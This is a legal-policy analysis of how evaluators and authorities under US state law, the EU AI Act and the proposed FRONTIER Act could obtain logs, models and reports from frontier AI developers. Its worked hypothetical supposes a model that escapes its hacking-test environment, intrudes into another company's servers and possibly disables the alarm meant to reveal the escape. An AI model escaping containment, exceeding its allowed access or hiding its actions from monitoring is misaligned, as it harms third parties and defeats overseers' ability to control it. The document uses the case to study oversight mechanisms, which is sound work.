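### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable government searches. The leading recent case on business records is *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The US Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

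This limit is easy to satisfy. An official can issue an administrative subpoena, often a simple form, without probable cause to believe that the business has broken a rule, and a review is needed only if the business objects. The Court did not disturb the duty to keep the registers, so a law requiring developers to preserve their logs should be consistent with *Patel*. Officials can also still inspect unannounced if a judge issues a warrant without first notifying the business.

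The Court applies a looser rule to "closely regulated" industries, but it had recognised only four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Rory Little's *Opinion analysis* says the decision appears to narrow this exception. Frontier AI can be dangerous, which helps the argument for adding it, but it has no long history of government inspection. Lawmakers would be unwise to rely on the exception when a review procedure is so easy to add.

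The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private verifier. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A court could easily treat a verifier's demands under the FRONTIER Act the same way. The bill provides for court review, since an attorney general would have to sue before a developer paid anything. But the daily penalty could build up while the developer waited for a ruling, which might make objecting too risky. Congress could suspend the penalty during a good-faith challenge and require the developer to preserve the evidence in the meantime. *Patel* similarly lets officers guard a register if they reasonably suspect that the owner will alter it before the hearing.

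Evaluations done by invitation don't raise a Fourth Amendment problem, because the developer has consented. The Fourth Amendment also doesn't prevent anyone from publishing what a lawful inspection found, though other duties of secrecy may.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include certain facts about costs in their advertisements. States have considerable freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about the terms of a service, but less freedom if the statement is controversial or concerns something other than those terms. The Court applied this distinction in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), ruling against a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state services,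 including abortion.

Two decisions of the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to AI regulation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that California probably could not make online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the reports went to the state rather than the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about requiring reports on how social media companies define and moderate hate speech and other contentious content.

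A developer could use these decisions to challenge a duty to write and publish assessments of its own catastrophic risks, such as the one in SB 53. California could answer that both earlier laws required companies to give opinions about lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns physical danger from a product. Drug makers and companies that sell shares routinely have to disclose risks. California's answer seems stronger, but the two decisions make the outcome uncertain.

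The compelled-speech objection is much weaker against access. A developer that hands over an existing log expresses no opinion, and courts routinely order companies to produce documents. If a verifier then writes that the model is dangerous, that is the verifier's opinion. Requests for new work fall in between. In 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone, Apple argued that the order would compel speech, but the government dropped the case before the court resolved the argument. A developer ordered to train a new model for an ablation could try the same argument. Legislators who want to avoid these disputes should ask developers mainly for existing records and working models, and leave the written judgement of risk to the verifier.

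## One incident under each framework: a worked comparison

Suppose an AI developer in California is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. On March 1, 2027, the model gets out of its test environment and into another company's servers in New York and Frankfurt. Nobody suffers physical harm, and the intrusion causes little damage. The developer discovers the intrusion on March 8 and shuts the model down.

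In this hypothetical case, the developer is large enough for every law and bill to apply, and it used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. It also sells other models in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. These assumptions remove some of the doubts about the real Hugging Face attack. At first, nobody knows whether the model hid its escape or the developer's monitoring missed it.

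### The first step for outside evaluators

An **independent researcher** may never hear of the incident. If she does, she can write to the developer, but it owes her no reply and faces no consequences if it refuses to help. She can test the developer's released models within the terms of service, though they may behave differently from the one that escaped. The company the model broke into may be more helpful, because it can choose to show her its server logs. Those would show what the model did there, but not its instructions or reasoning.

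That company might also sue. LawAI thinks there is a "colorable argument" that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers break-ins by AI agents, but courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. If the case went ahead, the researcher could examine the developer's evidence as the company's expert, but the entitlement to that evidence would belong to the company.

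An **invited investigator** can propose terms, but the developer owes her nothing until they sign an agreement. If the agreement resembles METR's with OpenAI, she will see the transcripts that the developer supplies and meet the staff it makes available. The developer may also choose the period she investigates. If that period starts on March 1, she can't find out whether earlier tests gave any warning. If the developer refuses a request that the agreement doesn't cover, she can only describe the gap in her report.

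An **embedded evaluator** is already on site and can ask for the logs as soon as she hears about the escape. On terms like Transluce's, an agreement to review alignment tests might not cover the logs of a hacking test. The developer could then refuse to share them, and she could publish the fact that it refused.

### The first step for public authorities

**California** probably has no claim to an incident report. Because nobody was hurt and the damage was small, only the deception category in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) could apply. If the monitoring simply missed the escape, that category doesn't apply either. If the model switched off an alarm, it is doubtful whether the category applies, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed certain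 categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This weakens the case for reading the Act to cover harmless escapes, although the deception category has no such condition.

Cal OES can ask the developer what happened, but SB 53 gives it no power to require an answer. It might learn something from the developer's next summary of risks from internal use, but it is also doubtful that a hacking test counts as "internal use". The state Attorney General is better placed to investigate, because a developer's safety framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, and breaking the framework is a violation even if no incident was reportable. The Attorney General could therefore subpoena the logs to check whether the developer had followed its framework, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena if the developer refused.

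California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations on extending the incident definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests that the governor doubted whether the current definition covers them. The order also mentions a new state law for certifying independent verification organizations, but the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the application criteria, which is probably too late for this incident. The law also does not appear to require developers to admit these organizations, since the order asks whether developers should have to embed them. The recommendations the governor announced in November would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, but they are only proposals.

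**New York** uses the same incident definition, so its claim to a report is equally doubtful. The Act also may not cover this model, because the New York State Senate limited it to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The model ran in California but sent commands to servers in New York, and a court might not count that as operating in New York. If the Act applies and the developer fails to file a required report, New York's attorney general can sue. The state office would see only a short report unless it had written rules requiring more.

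The **AI Office** can start with a formal request for information from the Commission, and the developer must answer it or risk a fine. The AI Office could then see the logs and, after a further decision, examine the model.

The Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident report, which is useful because the developer may have no duty to file one. The break-in may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and no released model was involved. LawAI mentions an argument that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement has to wait until its release. That argument doesn't apply if the developer never meant to release the model.

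The request may face a similar objection, since the Act exempts research. The Commission's safest approach would be to ask how the developer manages risks from the models it sells, and to request the logs as evidence about safeguards those models share with the unreleased model. The request probably wouldn't cover everything about the unreleased model.

If all the reporting duties applied, the deadlines would be March 11 in New York, March 13 under the Code and March 23 in California. These dates depend on when the developer learned of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. New York might argue that its 72 hours began earlier if, for example, an engineer had seen and dismissed a clear warning on March 3.

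### The first step for a licensed verifier

If the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, were in force as introduced, the developer would have to report the incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce by March 11. The bill covers a loss of control even without harm, but it doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could argue that it never lost control because it could always have shut the model down. That argument seems weak, since the developer didn't know for a week that the model had escaped.

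The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to send its verifier a copy of the report, so a verifier should ask at the start of its engagement for every incident report the developer files. Once it knows about the escape, it can request the logs, the model and interviews with staff. The developer must provide timely access to whatever is reasonably necessary, whether or not the escape counts as a loss of control. If the developer refuses, the verifier can refer the violation to an attorney general.

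The table assumes that the invited investigator and embedded evaluator have signed agreements and that the developer has hired a licensed verifier.

| Who holds the entitlement? | Against whom? | What does it cover? | Who can end it? | What follows a refusal or breach? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher: privilege | Developer | Tests of released models within the terms of service | Developer | Nothing | Contract |
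| Invited investigator: claim | Developer | Material the agreement lists | Both parties, or the developer if the agreement allows | Possible damages; she can report the gap | Contract |
| Embedded evaluator: claim | Developer | Agreed systems and records | Both parties, or the developer if the agreement allows | Possible damages; she can report the refusal | Contract |
| No particular evaluator: at most a moral claim | Developers that promised outside review | Access or audits in general terms | Developer | Bad publicity; possible action by the FTC | Public commitment |
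| Cal OES: claim | Developer | Short incident report; doubtful here | State legislature | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million | Enacted law |
| California Attorney General: power | Developer | Records relevant to a suspected violation | State legislature; a court can limit a subpoena | Court order | Enacted law |
| New York's office: claim | Developer | Short incident report; doubtful here | State legislature | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation | Enacted law |
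| AI Office: claim | Developer | Incident report; doubtful here | EU legislature | Possible fine | Enacted law; the five-day deadline is a public commitment |
| European Commission: power | Developer | Information and access to the model; reach doubtful here | EU legislature; EU courts can annul a decision | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enacted law |
| Licensed verifier: power | Developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Congress; probably the developer, by changing verifiers | An attorney general can seek up to $1 million a day and an injunction | Proposal |

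### If the developer refuses

Suppose the developer won't hand over the model's transcripts for March 1 to 8. The outcome depends on whether someone has a claim to those transcripts, or a power to create one, and can enforce it.

The independent researcher has neither a claim to the transcripts nor a power to demand them. The invited investigator and the embedded evaluator have a claim if their agreements list the transcripts, but a court may award only damages instead of ordering the developer to hand them over. Cal OES and New York's office can't demand transcripts under their current rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies disclose evidence and government bodies check their claims. In this incident, any checking would depend on the Attorney General's older investigative powers.

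LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony, direct the developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the developer's systems with outside experts. These powers would bring California much closer to the Commission's position. They would also let outside evaluators examine the systems as experts working for the state.

The maximum penalties differ greatly. If the developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and refuses for 60 days, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. The maximum under the FRONTIER Act would be $60 million. SB 53's maximum for failing to file an incident report is $1 million, and it applies only if the developer was required to file one.

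The Commission can also impose its fine without asking anyone else to act, whereas the verifier would depend on an attorney general.

### If the developer redacts the central finding

Now suppose the developer cooperates, and the evaluator finds that the model switched off the alarm that should have revealed its escape. The developer removes this finding from her draft, saying it would expose how its safeguards work. The public will learn of the finding only if she has an immunity protecting her privilege of publishing.

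Under METR's terms with OpenAI, the invited investigator has no such immunity for non-public facts, though she can tell readers about an important redaction. Under Transluce's terms, the embedded evaluator can't publish results about an internal-only model, but she can take the finding to the board's safety committee. Under Apollo's terms, the developer can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but could still claim that the details are confidential.

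The independent researcher has the least access of anyone but the most freedom to publish what she finds. If she works out from the other company's logs that the model disabled the alarm, the developer has no contractual power to edit her report, provided she has not promised to keep those logs secret.

A developer that redacts a finding still has duties to the authorities. By reading the draft, it learns of possible deception against its monitoring, which is the only ground on which the incident could meet California's and New York's definitions of a reportable incident. In New York, the developer could then have to report the redacted finding within 72 hours. This duty would still be doubtful, because one disabled alarm may not show enough added risk.

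The evaluator could file her own report with Cal OES, but the developer might sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. The Commission could demand the full text but has no general duty to publish what it learns.

A licensed verifier would submit its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep the finding from the government by editing the public version, which it must publish within 30 days. The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows redactions reasonably necessary to protect, among other things, "risk-prevention mechanisms", and details of the alarm might qualify. But the developer could probably describe the failure without explaining how the alarm works, so removing the whole finding would be hard to justify.

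The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could trigger a review of an overbroad redaction, but the verifier couldn't. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the bill permits the redaction. The bill doesn't say what happens if it doesn't, but publishing an improperly redacted report probably violates the developer's duty to publish, so an attorney general could seek an injunction. The verifier would have a secure way to inform the government, but no clear immunity for telling the public.

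### If the developer ends the engagement

Suppose instead that the developer dismisses the evaluator the day after she asks for the alarm's logs. She can continue only if she has an immunity against dismissal.

An invited or embedded evaluator has that immunity only if her contract denies the developer the power to dismiss her. Otherwise the dismissal takes effect, and the most she can get is damages. An independent researcher has no engagement the developer can end, but the developer can close her account.

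A safety employee at the developer may have more protection than either kind of evaluator. If the developer retaliates against her for making a report that SB 53 protects, she can ask for a temporary court order while her case proceeds. The California Legislature told courts to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant the order. An outside evaluator can't use this remedy. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York law omits both whistleblower protections and third-party audits, so that Act would not help the employee or the outside evaluator.

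The developer can't dismiss a public authority, so the Commission could continue its inquiry. It could also appoint the dismissed evaluator as its expert, but it would have to consider whether her recent contract with the developer compromised her independence.

The licensed verifier's position is less certain. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to retain a verifier, but it has no clear rule on replacing one during an investigation. If the developer went without a verifier, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If it immediately hired another licensed verifier, it would probably comply, and the new verifier would have to start over.

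The dismissed verifier might rely on the bill's wording, which requires access for "an IVO", not "the IVO" that the developer has retained. This reading is doubtful, because the access must be necessary for an assessment that the bill requires, and normally only the retained verifier carries one out. Alternatively, the Under Secretary could order a licensed verifier to prepare a report after a critical safety incident. Nothing in that power expressly excludes the dismissed verifier, so it could probably be ordered to finish the work. But the bill requires the developer to keep supporting materials for five years after an assessment is complete, and it's unclear whether this covers evidence from an assessment that the developer cut short.
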